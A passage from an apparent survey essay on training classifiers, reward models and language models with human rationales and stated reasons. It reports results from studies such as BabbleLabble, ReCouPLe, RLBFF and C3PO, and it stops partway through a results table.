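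With 1,600 training reviews, the marks raised accuracy on 200 other reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking only half of the training reviews raised it to 91.7%. Marking phrases roughly doubled the time most annotators spent on a review. The unmarked text mattered too, since a classifier trained only on the marked phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

Zaidan and colleagues did not ask annotators whether a phrase would matter in other reviews. But their classifier has only one weight for each word, so a higher weight for "enchanting" applies wherever the word appears, including in "nothing about this film is enchanting". Using one weight per word relies on the assumption Kagan criticized, that a factor adds the same amount in every case. If the word often appears in unfavorable reviews, training will lower its weight, but the lower weight also applies everywhere.

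Even within one review, annotators can disagree about whether a phrase supports a favorable or an unfavorable label. One annotator marked part of "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a favorable label, and another marked part of it as a reason for an unfavorable one. The sentence as a whole is favorable, but "numerous flaws" would be unfavorable on its own.

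*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) treats the marks as evidence to interpret. It models how an annotator who knows which features matter chooses what to mark, and the learner infers those features from the marks, much like the pragmatic listener in rational-speech-act models. The model allows for annotators who skip important phrases or mark some kinds of phrase more readily than others, though the learner still ends up with general weights.

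### Written explanations turned into rules

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, extended reasons in the most direct way, by turning each written explanation into a rule and applying it to every unlabeled text they had.

One of their tasks was to decide whether a news sentence suggests that two people are married. In one sentence, Joan Ridsdale received a tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The annotator labeled the two as married because "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name. Their system, BabbleLabble, processes such explanations as follows:

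1. It translates the explanation into several possible rules, since the wording can be ambiguous. For example, "right before" could mean "immediately before" or "to the right".
2. It discards any rule that gives the wrong label to the example the annotator was explaining.
3. It discards rules that give every text the same label, and rules that largely duplicate others. If several versions of one explanation remain, it keeps the version that covers the fewest texts.
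4. It applies the remaining rules to thousands of unlabeled texts. It estimates each rule's reliability from how often the rule agrees with the others, and uses these estimates to combine conflicting labels.
5. It trains a classifier on the combined labels.

The third step favors a narrow scope only when choosing among readings of the annotator's words. The chosen rule still applies to every text that fits its wording, even if the text bears little resemblance to the original.

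For each of three tasks, 30 explanations produced 102 to 156 candidate rules, and at most 23% of these were correct translations. The filters removed over 95% of the incorrect rules. For each task, 19 to 28 rules remained, and on average 86% of them were correct.

Even a correct translation of an annotator's reason can produce a bad rule. Another annotator wrote that two people were married because "husband" came right before the first person's name. That reason fit the original sentence, but the correctly translated rule was only 13.6% accurate on the sentences it covered. This is probably because a phrase like "her husband Gordon" usually refers back to a woman already mentioned, so the next person named is someone other than his wife. Changing the rule to look for "husband" before the second name raised its accuracy to 66.2%.

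The classifiers still learned a lot from a few explanations. The table gives their F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as labeling 60 examples.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two people married? | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
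| Does this enzyme act on this protein? | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

Part of the success came from the final classifier, which could learn patterns that no annotator had mentioned. In the disease task, it gave a high weight to the phrase "could produce a" between a chemical and a disease. Without the filters, the average score fell from 46.6 to 31.2. But replacing the translation program with perfect translations raised the average only from 46.6 to 46.8, so misread explanations were no longer the main source of error. Rules that applied too broadly or missed relevant cases probably caused more of it.

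Someone wrote the disease explanations by translating rules from an existing computer program into English, so the disease task is a weaker test of reasons people give spontaneously.

### Learning where a rule applies

Suppose an annotator labels "I highly recommend this modest priced cellular phone" as positive, and writes the rule that any review containing "highly recommend" is positive. The rule works for many other reviews but fails on "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service", where the reviewer is not recommending the phone. In Dancy's terms, the rest of the sentence disables the reason. Marking "highly recommend" in the first review would not teach a classifier about such exceptions, because nothing in that review disables the reason.

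Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, argue that people tend to write rules that are too broad. They assume that a rule is reliable for texts close to the example that prompted it and may fail on texts further from it. Alongside the classifier, they train a second network to estimate whether a rule should apply to each text it matches.

The second network learns that a rule applies to its own example, and that it does not apply to a labeled text where it gives the wrong answer. For unlabeled texts, training penalizes disagreement between the two networks:

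penalty = −ln(1 − P(rule applies) × (1 − P(rule's label is right)))

Suppose the classifier gives the review about poor service a 20% chance of being positive. If the second network gives the rule a 90% chance of applying, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.27. If it gives the rule a 10% chance, the penalty is about 0.08. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by narrowing the rule, without changing the classifier's prediction for the review.

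The researchers tested this on questions that fall into six categories, such as descriptions, people and abbreviations. In 90 minutes, they turned 68 labeled questions into 68 rules, covering an average of 124 questions each. They wrote one rule from the question "How do you throw a housewarming party?" It labels questions that begin with phrases like "how do" and "what does" as requests for a description, so it would mislabel "What does NASA stand for?", which asks about an abbreviation. Overall, the rules gave the right label only 64% of the time.

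A classifier trained on the 68 labeled questions alone was 72.9% accurate. Adding labels chosen by a majority vote of the applicable rules lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs. When Awasthi and colleagues also trained a second network to learn where each rule applied, accuracy was 11.7 points higher than with the labeled questions alone. The rules were right in 98% of the cases where the second network judged them applicable.

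Both experiments used the same rules, so the difference came from how the researchers applied them. This is unusually direct evidence that reasons can be nearly useless when applied as broadly as their wording suggests but valuable when applied more narrowly. The 98% figure does not measure how many correct applications the second network also blocked, but the higher overall accuracy suggests that the network prevented more errors than any undergeneralization caused. Gains were smaller on four other tasks.

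### When explanations help

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) asked why explanations often fail to improve a classifier. They trained a search component to find relevant explanations from the training examples for each new text, and the classifier then read those explanations together with the text. In this method, a reason applies to whichever texts the search component matches it to.

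They first used an invented task that let them control how useful the explanations were. A typical example is a sequence of 20 numbers that begins with 962 and 1. The 962 stands for two pairs of numbers, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The 1 means that the first pair matters, so the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation lists 962 and both pairs. Ten training sequences shared each explanation, so an explanation for one sequence was useful for nine others.

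With 5,000 training sequences, the classifier was about 98% accurate when it could use earlier explanations, roughly 37 points better than without them. Training on 50,000 sequences without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%. But the explanations helped only if the search component could find the right ones. When the researchers removed the number that linked a sequence to its explanation, accuracy fell to 54.7%.

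In another version, the explanation gave only the relevant pair of numbers, which a person would probably find easier. Accuracy was only about 75%, because the model did not learn that it should count them. A correct and relevant reason can therefore fail to help a model that has not learned how to use it.

Hase and Bansal then tried three existing datasets and found no significant improvement from explanations on any. On the largest, e-SNLI, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. The e-SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a baby who likes playing with a guitar, and the second is "A blonde baby." The annotator explained that the second sentence does not follow because "Not all babies are blonde."

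That explanation, read literally, helps only with other questions about blonde babies. The annotator did not state the more useful reason, which is that a second sentence does not follow from the first if it adds a detail the first left open. A learner would have to work out this broader reason before it could apply the explanation to a question about, say, a wooden chair.

Hase and Bansal suggest six conditions for their method to work. An explanation must give the model information it could not easily infer from the text, and it must be relevant to other cases. An easily recognized feature must link it to those cases, and the model must be able to learn how to interpret it. The classifier must work reasonably well before the search component can learn from it, and vice versa. Hase and Bansal could not tell which conditions the three datasets failed to meet.

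They tested a language model from 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current models, which interpret written explanations far better. They also predicted that better models would need fewer explanations because they had already learned more, but would make better use of the ones they received.

### Whether the marked words are enough

People who mark words often leave out information that a classifier needs. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give an example from a fact-checking task. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. According to the accompanying text, the two companies agreed to produce films together, and a Chinese company, Wanda Group, has owned Legendary since 2016. The annotator did not mark the part about Wanda, and without it the claim is much harder to recognize as false. Given only the marked words, the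 classifier labeled the claim as supported.

A rationale is *sufficient* if the marked words alone are enough to support the right label. Carton and colleagues tested this by showing only the marked words to a classifier trained on full texts. On a reading comprehension task, its accuracy rose from 68% with the full text to 74% with only the marked words, because hiding the rest removed distractions.

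However, the classifier mislabeled the other 26% of cases when it saw only the marked words. It would have labeled 27% of those cases correctly with the full text, so hiding the unmarked words turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all cases.

The researchers also trained models in which one part selects words and another predicts the label from those words. On the reading comprehension task, training the first part to imitate the annotators raised its agreement with them from an F1 score of 22.2 to 46.5, but the accuracy of the labels barely changed, going from 67.2% to 67.0%. The table compares this approach with an ordinary classifier and with the best of the variants they tried.

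| Task | Ordinary classifier | Trained to imitate the marks | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Fact-checking | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The best variants all treated the marks more loosely, tagging the selected words as important but leaving the rest of the text visible so the classifier could use background the annotator had not marked. On two of the tasks, they also penalized the model more for missing a marked word than for selecting an extra one. This suits incomplete rationales, such as the reviewer's comment, which leaves out the weakness of the evidence.

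The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Carton and colleagues tried 72 variants on each of the first two tasks and 36 on the third. The improvement on the third task was not statistically significant. Ignoring the insufficient rationales during training did not improve accuracy on any task, possibly because the model then had too little to learn from.

### Whether classifiers rely on the marked words

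A classifier can learn to highlight the words people mark while basing its label on something else. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this in a common training method. The method uses a model's *attention*, a set of weights that control how much each word contributes as the model builds up its representation of a text. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

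total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The label loss measures errors in the model's predicted labels, and the explanation loss measures how much the model's attention differs from the human marks. The researchers choose λ to set how much the marks count.

The classifiers were trained on short excerpts from film reviews, then tested on other kinds of review. With attention training, the average F1 score rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on a separate set of full-length film reviews and stayed at about 94 on excerpts like those used in training. We hope a good reason will help the learner most on unfamiliar cases, and that seems to have happened here.

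But the improvement probably had another cause. Training raised the agreement between the marks and the attention in the model's last layer from 35.6 to 78.6 on a 100-point scale. Other methods of tracing which words affected the label found little or no change in agreement, and one gave 58.5 before training and 58.4 after. Training had reduced the explanation loss by changing attention in the one layer where the researchers measured it, but the model otherwise went on using much the same words.

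When Ferreira and colleagues forced the whole model to rely on the marked words, it usually performed worse. With one method, the score on the full-length film reviews fell to 75.8. They suggest that ordinary attention training helps partly by making unusually bad training runs less common.

Making a classifier agree more closely with the words annotators marked can reduce its accuracy, but does not always. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained classifiers on full texts and on the marked words alone, and varied the balance between the two. On hate speech, a simple classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points in agreement but lost 9.4 points in accuracy. On film reviews, the same type of classifier improved slightly on both measures. For small language models, accuracy never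 changed by as much as one point.

### Results since 2025

A natural response to these mixed results is to look for a way to tell in advance which rationales will help. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficiency could do this. They measured it on a continuous scale:

sufficiency score = P(right label, given the full text) − P(right label, given only the marked words)

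If a model gives the right label a probability of 70% from the full text and 90% from the marked words, the score is −0.2. Confusingly, a lower score means the rationale is more sufficient. The researchers expected low-scoring rationales to be the most useful for training.

One study used six datasets, divided into 14 tasks, and four small language models, including BERT and GPT-Neo. Training the models' attention on annotators' rationales improved average performance on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The improvements were consistent across repeated runs in 83% of cases for BERT and in none for GPT-Neo.

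Rationales helped most clearly when BERT had to recognize arguments on topics absent from its training data. They raised its F1 score by 14% on those topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. Marking an argument's wording could plausibly steer a model away from words specific to one topic. But none of the other three models improved consistently on new topics, and Ferreira and colleagues' findings are a reason to check whether BERT came to rely on the marked words.

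Sufficiency did not predict which rationales would help. In some of the tasks Kamp and colleagues examined closely, the models were right more often on texts where the marked words were least sufficient (those with high scores). The score seems to depend heavily on how the rest of the text affects the model, so it is a poor measure of the reason's value.

On a set of hate speech posts, the models generally learned more from all the words that at least one annotator had marked than from only those that every annotator had marked. Requiring agreement may remove words that are part of a good reason.

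Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied this kind of disagreement. As a control, they trained some classifiers on randomly chosen words instead of the words that annotators had marked. On Portuguese comments about politicians, accuracy was 90.4% with either set. On English posts, it was 69.6% with the marked words and 65.9% with random words. A classifier trained on rationales can therefore do well without having learned anything from the annotators' choice of words, and a study without this control could easily miss that.

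The Portuguese classifier trained on human marks did highlight words that matched the annotators' choices more closely, so the marks had some effect. Muscato and colleagues also tried preserving the annotators' disagreements by giving each word a graded importance and each text a mixture of labels. On the English posts, a measure of how well the classifier reflected the spread of annotators' labels then rose from 64.4% to 70.2%. But they changed the labels and the rationales together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rationales. They also trained each classifier with only one random seed, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

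Other recent designs let a classifier move away from the human marks. *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes a hate speech classifier that trains its attention on human marks in one stage and on words chosen by an automatic explanation method in the next. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a classifier for moral language that predicts which words people would mark and combines this prediction with its ordinary attention:

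combined attention = (1 − α) × ordinary attention + α × predicted marks

Training sets α between 0, where the classifier ignores the predicted marks, and 1, where it relies on them entirely. Because α is the same for every text, it cannot make "highly recommend" count in a sincere recommendation but not in a complaint about poor service. The classifier would have to learn that difference from the surrounding words. Awasthi and colleagues' method instead estimates for each text whether the rule applies.

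## Reward models trained on preferences with reasons

A reward model usually learns only from comparisons, whereas a text classifier learns from labels that describe each text. Several research groups have tried to improve reward models' scores by adding the reasons for the preferences.

### What a comparison leaves open

When a person prefers A to B, training adjusts the model's scores to reduce this loss, which uses the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula:

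loss = −ln P(A preferred to B)

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if A leads by two points. The loss depends only on the size of the lead, so a lead from the wrong feature reduces it as much as an equal lead from the right feature.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every training comparison pairs a recording of the arm handling a large red box with one of it handling a small blue box, and the person always prefers the recording with the large red box. The table shows how two simple scoring rules would compare the boxes.

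| Scoring rule | Lead of large red over small blue | Lead of large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points for a large box | 2 | 2 |
| 2 points for a red box | 2 | −2 |

Both rules have a loss of 0.13 on every training comparison, and a thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. But when the colors change, the second rule favors the small red box. Relying on a feature that merely accompanied what the person wanted is called *causal confusion*. The comment "because it picks up the large box" would distinguish the two rules, much as the drug-dose reviewer's comment suggests that doubt, rather than brevity, explains her choice.

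### A reason as a direction

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to divide the reward into two parts:

1. A trainable network converts a recording of the robot's behavior, called a trajectory, into a list of numbers, φ.
2. A language model converts the task description into a second list, θ, and the reason into a third, ψ. Training does not change this language model.
3. The total reward is φ·θ, which means multiplying the matching entries of φ and θ and adding up the results.
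4. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a part at right angles to it. Each part contributes its own share of the reward.

The two shares are:

aligned reward = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / (ψ·ψ)

residual reward = φ·θ − aligned reward

This example uses lists of two entries, though real lists are much longer. Suppose a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B "because the box is larger". Let φ be (3, 1) for A and (1, 4) for B, let the reason ψ be (1, 0), and let the task θ be (1, 1).

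| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reward | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Residual reward | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Total reward | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The total reward favors B by 1, so the model gives the person's actual choice a probability of only 27%. The aligned reward favors A by 2, which gives 88%. Ordinary training could correct the total by raising A's score for any feature at all, including its color. ReCouPLe restricts the correction with three loss terms:

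- The *reason loss* applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the aligned reward alone. Here it is 0.13.
- The *consistency loss* discourages the residual reward from explaining the preference. It comes in two versions.
- The *ratio loss* penalizes the model if the aligned reward makes up too much of the whole. For A, its share is 3 out of 4, or 75%, so a limit of 60% would produce a penalty of 0.15. This prevents the network from putting everything it learns about a task into the reason's direction.

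Training minimizes a weighted sum of the three terms. The trained model scores new trajectories by their total reward, so it needs a task description but not a stated reason.

In the formula for the aligned reward, the reason's weight in a new task depends on ψ·θ, the match between the reason and the task description. If the new task were (0, 1), the size of the box would not affect the reward, and if it were (−1, 1), a larger box would lower it. The language model's representation of the two phrases determines this match, and the person who gave the reason does not control it. If a developer used the same method on the drug-dose comment, the weight of an admission of doubt in archaeology or arithmetic would depend on the wording of those tasks.

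### The whole reason or only the main one

The strict version of the consistency loss, ReCouPLe-EC, is the squared difference between the two residual rewards. In the example it is (1 − 4)² = 9. It is zero only when the residuals are equal, so using it assumes that the stated reason is the whole reason for the preference.

The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, treats the stated reason only as the main one. It encourages the aligned reward to favor the chosen trajectory by more than the residual does, and it adds the ordinary loss on the total reward. If D is A's lead in aligned reward and d is its lead in residual reward, the loss is:

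ln(1 + e^(−(D − d))) + ln(1 + e^(−(D + d)))

With D = 2 and d = −3, this comes to 1.32. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, because the total reward still ranks the pair wrongly. Both versions are lowest when d is zero. But if training raised D to 6 and left d at −3, the looser loss would fall to about 0.05, while the strict one would still be 9.

The difference matters whenever the rejected option has merits. Under the reason model of precedent, the reviewer's comment implies that the admission of doubt outweighed answer B's longer explanation. The looser version can represent this because the residual can favor B while the aligned reward favors A by more. The strict version pushes the model to value the two answers equally apart from the admission of doubt.

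Hwang and colleagues recommend the strict version when a few recurring reasons explain most preferences and the options differ little in other ways. They recommend the looser version when people have many different reasons and the other differences matter.

### Swapped colors and an unseen task

They first tested the method in a simulation where a robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube was always red in two of these tasks and always blue in the other two, and every preference came with the reason that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colors and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the trajectory with the larger cube.

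| Training | Task | One task, no reasons | Several tasks, no reasons | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | Pick | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Two tasks | Place | 83.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 80.7% |
| Four tasks | Pick | 54.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Four tasks | Push | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four tasks | Place | 83.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.7% |
| Four tasks | Pull | 86.7% | 90.7% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

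With two training tasks, the strict version did much better than the models trained without reasons. With four, its advantage over the multi-task model shrank to 6.6 points on Pick and 4 on Place. The two tied on Push, where the multi-task model was already perfect, and the strict version did worse on Pull. The advantage shrank partly because the model without reasons improved on Pick, from 60.0% to 70.7%, when it trained on four tasks instead of two. More varied comparisons can apparently provide some of the same benefit as reasons.

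These models received each cube's size and color as numbers. Reasons helped more when the models had to learn from images, where color is harder to ignore. A model trained on Pick alone without reasons was right only 16.7% of the time after the swap, far worse than guessing, so it was probably following color. Among models trained on four image tasks, the one without reasons reached 53.3% on Pick, and both versions of ReCouPLe reached 96.0%.

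The looser version did best when the reasons varied. In another test, the misleading feature was the background color, and the reasons included "pushes puck closer to goal" and "guides puck past wall". After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the looser version scored 79.3% and 90.0% on the two tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version. The multi-task model without reasons scored 36.7% and 22.7%.

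To see whether reasons would carry over to a new task, Hwang and colleagues trained models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested them on lifting the puck with no wall. Accuracy was 54.7% without reasons, 66.3% with the strict version, and 62.7% with the looser one. These results are modest. Guessing would give 50%, and the test had only 100 pairs, so the strict version got about 12 more pairs right than training without reasons. The strict version also beat the looser one even though the reasons varied, which does not fit the researchers' advice about when to use each.

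Most of ReCouPLe's benefit in the color tests came from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy in the two-task setting fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to that of the multi-task model trained without reasons. Giving size as the reason helped little unless the training also discouraged other explanations. The method did not need a reason for every comparison. The strict version still scored 78.3% on Pick when only a quarter of the pairs had one.

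### Reasons generated from a known reward

The researchers assigned the reasons in these experiments by rule instead of collecting them from people. In the color tests, they attached the true statement that the cube was larger to every pair. For the puck tasks, the simulator's reward was a sum of known components, such as getting a firm grip or reaching the goal. A program chose the trajectory with the higher total, then picked a component at random as the reason, favoring those on which the chosen trajectory had the biggest advantage. If that trajectory led by 2 on one component and by 1 on the only other, the program would pick the first 73% of the time.

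A reason picked this way might be minor, but it was always part of the true reward. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when a person sincerely cites something that played no part in the choice, as many people did after the switched photographs. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

The experiments also did not test whether the model applies a reason only as far as the speaker intended. The larger cube was the right one in every color task, so a model that applied "the cube is larger" everywhere would have made no mistakes. A suitable test would add a task in which the person wants the smaller cube, perhaps because it has to fit through a slot, and check whether the model still favors the larger one.

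### Inferring what did not matter

An earlier method also used reasons to rule out other explanations. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people compare pairs of mushrooms, say which they preferred on each feature, and describe the features that mattered to the choice. The method assumes that any feature a person leaves out was irrelevant, and it makes new training pairs by swapping the values of the omitted features.

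Suppose mushroom A has a poison level of 0 and a weight of 1, and mushroom B has a poison level of 10 and a weight of 2. A person prefers A because it is less poisonous. The method adds a pair with the weights swapped and A still preferred. If a mushroom has six features and the person mentions two, one answer can produce up to 15 extra pairs.

Weight might be irrelevant to all mushrooms, or only to this choice between these two weights. Peng and colleagues made the second, more cautious assumption, so they swapped only the values in the original pair rather than trying every possible weight. They were less cautious about the features people did mention. Their model adds up a separate score for each feature, so a feature counts for the same amount in every mushroom, which is the assumption Kagan rejected.

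For the drug-dose pair, this method would add a comparison in which answer A is long, answer B is short, and A still wins because it admits doubt. That would help if the reviewer's comment was accurate. If she actually chose the original A because it was short, the added pair would teach the model to prefer the answer she would have rejected.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 people, 12 for each of three types of question. The model trained on descriptions and feature comparisons learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than one trained only on choices between mushrooms, especially when few features mattered. But the researchers had given the participants scoring rules to work from, so the participants knew which features ought to matter, unlike a reviewer who has to work out her own reasons.

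In Hwang and colleagues' color tests, an adaptation of this method scored 62.0% on Pick in the two-task setting, barely above the 60.0% of the model without reasons. Their adaptation trained the model to score the reason as well as the choice but left out the swapped pairs, so the result is weak evidence of how the full method would have done.

### Reasons written by machines

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, applied reasons to language models. They started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. To each comparison they added a rationale that another language model, or the same one, had written after being told which answer was better. They then added a term to the loss:

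loss = preference loss − γ × ln P(rationale, given the question and the preference)

The model has to learn both to favor the preferred answer and to produce the rationale, and the constant γ sets how much the rationale counts. Unlike in ReCouPLe, no term requires the preference to depend on the reason. Any effect the rationale has on the model's answers comes from using the same network for both tasks.

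The rationales still made a large difference. On one dataset, a model trained without them needed about 9,000 comparisons to beat its starting version around 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. With rationales, it needed about 3,000.

Just and colleagues also compared general rationales, which explained a preference in broad terms such as clarity or conciseness, with detailed ones that referred to the particular question and answers. Models learned faster from the general rationales. The researchers suggest that the model can transfer what it learns from them more easily because the same broad features recur across many examples. But a model can also apply a general reason where it doesn't fit. On the same dataset, the model trained with rationales wrote answers less than a fifth as long, on average, as the model trained without them. The shorter answers may be an improvement, and the model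 that wrote them was slightly more accurate on a set of trivia questions, at 35.7% compared with 34.9%. The researchers did not test whether it also gave short answers to people who wanted detail.

The content of the rationales clearly mattered. When Just and colleagues paired each detailed rationale with the wrong question, the resulting model lost 99% of its comparisons with a model trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the resulting model lost 87%. These errors are extreme, though. A language model that has been told which answer won can easily write a plausible but mistaken reason, which is much harder to notice.

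Later work has tried to filter out poor explanations. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a reward model for images trained on machine-written rationales that had passed a consistency check. The model needed a tenth to a twentieth as much training data as comparable models.

### Reasons written by people

Training on human-written reasons has had more mixed results. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected written justifications for about 7,000 comparisons of language-model answers. A model they trained to write a justification before choosing an answer scored 88.1 on a standard test of reward models, while one trained to give only the choice scored 90.0. Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch on the same comparisons, without the justifications, scored between 91.5 and 92.7.

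The researchers suspect that a model can infer on its own why an answer is better, perhaps more effectively than by imitating people's explanations. They caution that the dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed structure. Training on up to three justifications per comparison instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1. Nearly all the gain came from hard questions in general conversation, the kind of material the justifications covered. The score on mathematics and code did not improve, so the extra reasons seem to have helped little outside the subject they covered.

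In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned people's comments into yes-or-no principles. In one example, a reviewer writes that some code would be better with a comment on line 5, where the answer had changed a symbol. A language model turns this into the principle "includes inline comments", with the verdict "no". The researchers kept a principle only if the answer's other reviewers made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. When three people checked 126 examples, a majority agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

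The reward model then learns to judge whether a given answer satisfies a given principle. It can outperform a Bradley-Terry model trained on matched data, and a user can choose which principle to apply. This separates recognizing a feature from deciding where it matters. For the drug-dose comment, the model could learn to recognize an admission of doubt, and a developer could apply that principle to medical questions but not to arithmetic. But the extraction removes conditions the reviewer may have had in mind. More than half of the principles are a single word, such as "clarity", and the reviewer who wanted a comment on line 5 may not want one on every line.

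Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, let a model decide which points matter in each new case. They trained reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. With only two options, such a model can easily make the right choice after a bad critique, and ordinary training would reward it anyway. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 pairs and only the preferences for another 48,000. Their method works as follows:

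1. A second model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover.
2. A checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique.
3. The critique gets a score of 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect would give 6/9, or about 0.67.
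4. The reward model earns credit for this score only if it also chose the right answer.

For the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the second model writes its own list. Training rewards lists that score critiques that led to the right choice above those that led to the wrong one. The human reasons all come from one dataset, while the other pairs include mathematics, safety and creative writing, so the method extends people's criteria well beyond the dataset they came from. It does so selectively by writing a new list for each pair, much as Awasthi and colleagues' second network estimated whether a rule applied to each text. The resulting reward models did better than the alternatives on all seven tests. However, those tests measured agreement with preferences, and a list can predict the preferred answer without containing the points that the original critics would have made.

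Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also had people give reasons, collecting 350 comparisons of a simulated robot vehicle's routes with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". Their reward model predicts both the preferences and the tags. Adding its score to the ordinary task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. But the robot trained on the task reward alone had no human feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasons and how much from the preferences.

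*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons to set how strongly each preference counts. A person watched pairs of short clips of a racing car. If she rejected a clip because the car drove onto the grass, the reward model was trained to predict a 100% chance that she would prefer the other clip. If she gave any other reason, such as speed, the target was 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model meets the 75% target exactly when it scores the preferred clip about 1.1 points higher, whereas a larger gap always fits the 100% target better.

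Cars trained this way spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, although they also covered less of the track. Giving a reason added only about half a second to each answer. The researchers then introduced errors. Changing 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe did only limited harm, but the method failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Mistaken reasons may therefore be especially harmful in a system that gives some reasons extra weight.

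The safety reason also carried over to new conditions. On narrower roads and very sharp turns, the car usually tried to stay on the road even if it had to stop. It still drove well when the researchers changed the color of the grass or the road, but it did much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to recognize road as gray and grass as green. The person's reason had made avoiding grass more important, but the model still identified grass by its color.

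## Language models that apply feedback outside its intended scope

People usually give a language model feedback by telling it what to change, rather than by comparing pairs of answers. For example, a user might say, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The model should then leave emojis out of emails to the boss but write a friend's birthday message as it did before.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the emoji example in *RLVF*, where they also use the term "overgeneralization". They measured the problem in a language model and proposed a training method to reduce it.

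### Training change in one place and stability elsewhere

Stephan and colleagues collected 100 pieces of feedback, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. Each was meant to apply only in some contexts. One of them asked for code without any explanation in reply to specific Python questions. For each piece of feedback they assembled three kinds of prompt:

- In scope, where the feedback applies: "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
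- Near scope, where the topic is related but the feedback does not apply: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- Out of scope, where nothing is related: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 wrote the first two kinds, and the third came from an existing collection. The method, C3PO, then works as follows:

1. The model answers all the prompts as it normally would.
2. It rewrites its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
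3. Direct preference optimization trains it to favor each rewritten answer over the original.
4. On the other prompts, it trains on its own original answers, so that its behavior there stays the same.

The last two steps happen together, by minimizing a single loss:

loss = preference loss (in scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (out of scope) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near scope)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behavior. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less where it applied, and reduced overgeneralization only slightly.

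They compared each new answer with the original model's answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 usually judged which followed the feedback better, on a scale from −1 to 1. The in-scope score is the average, so higher is better. The out-of-scope score is the average size of the change in either direction, so lower is better. The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and 1 minus the out-of-scope score.

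| Method | In scope | Outside scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitate the rewritten answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Imitate them, and the original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference training in scope only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
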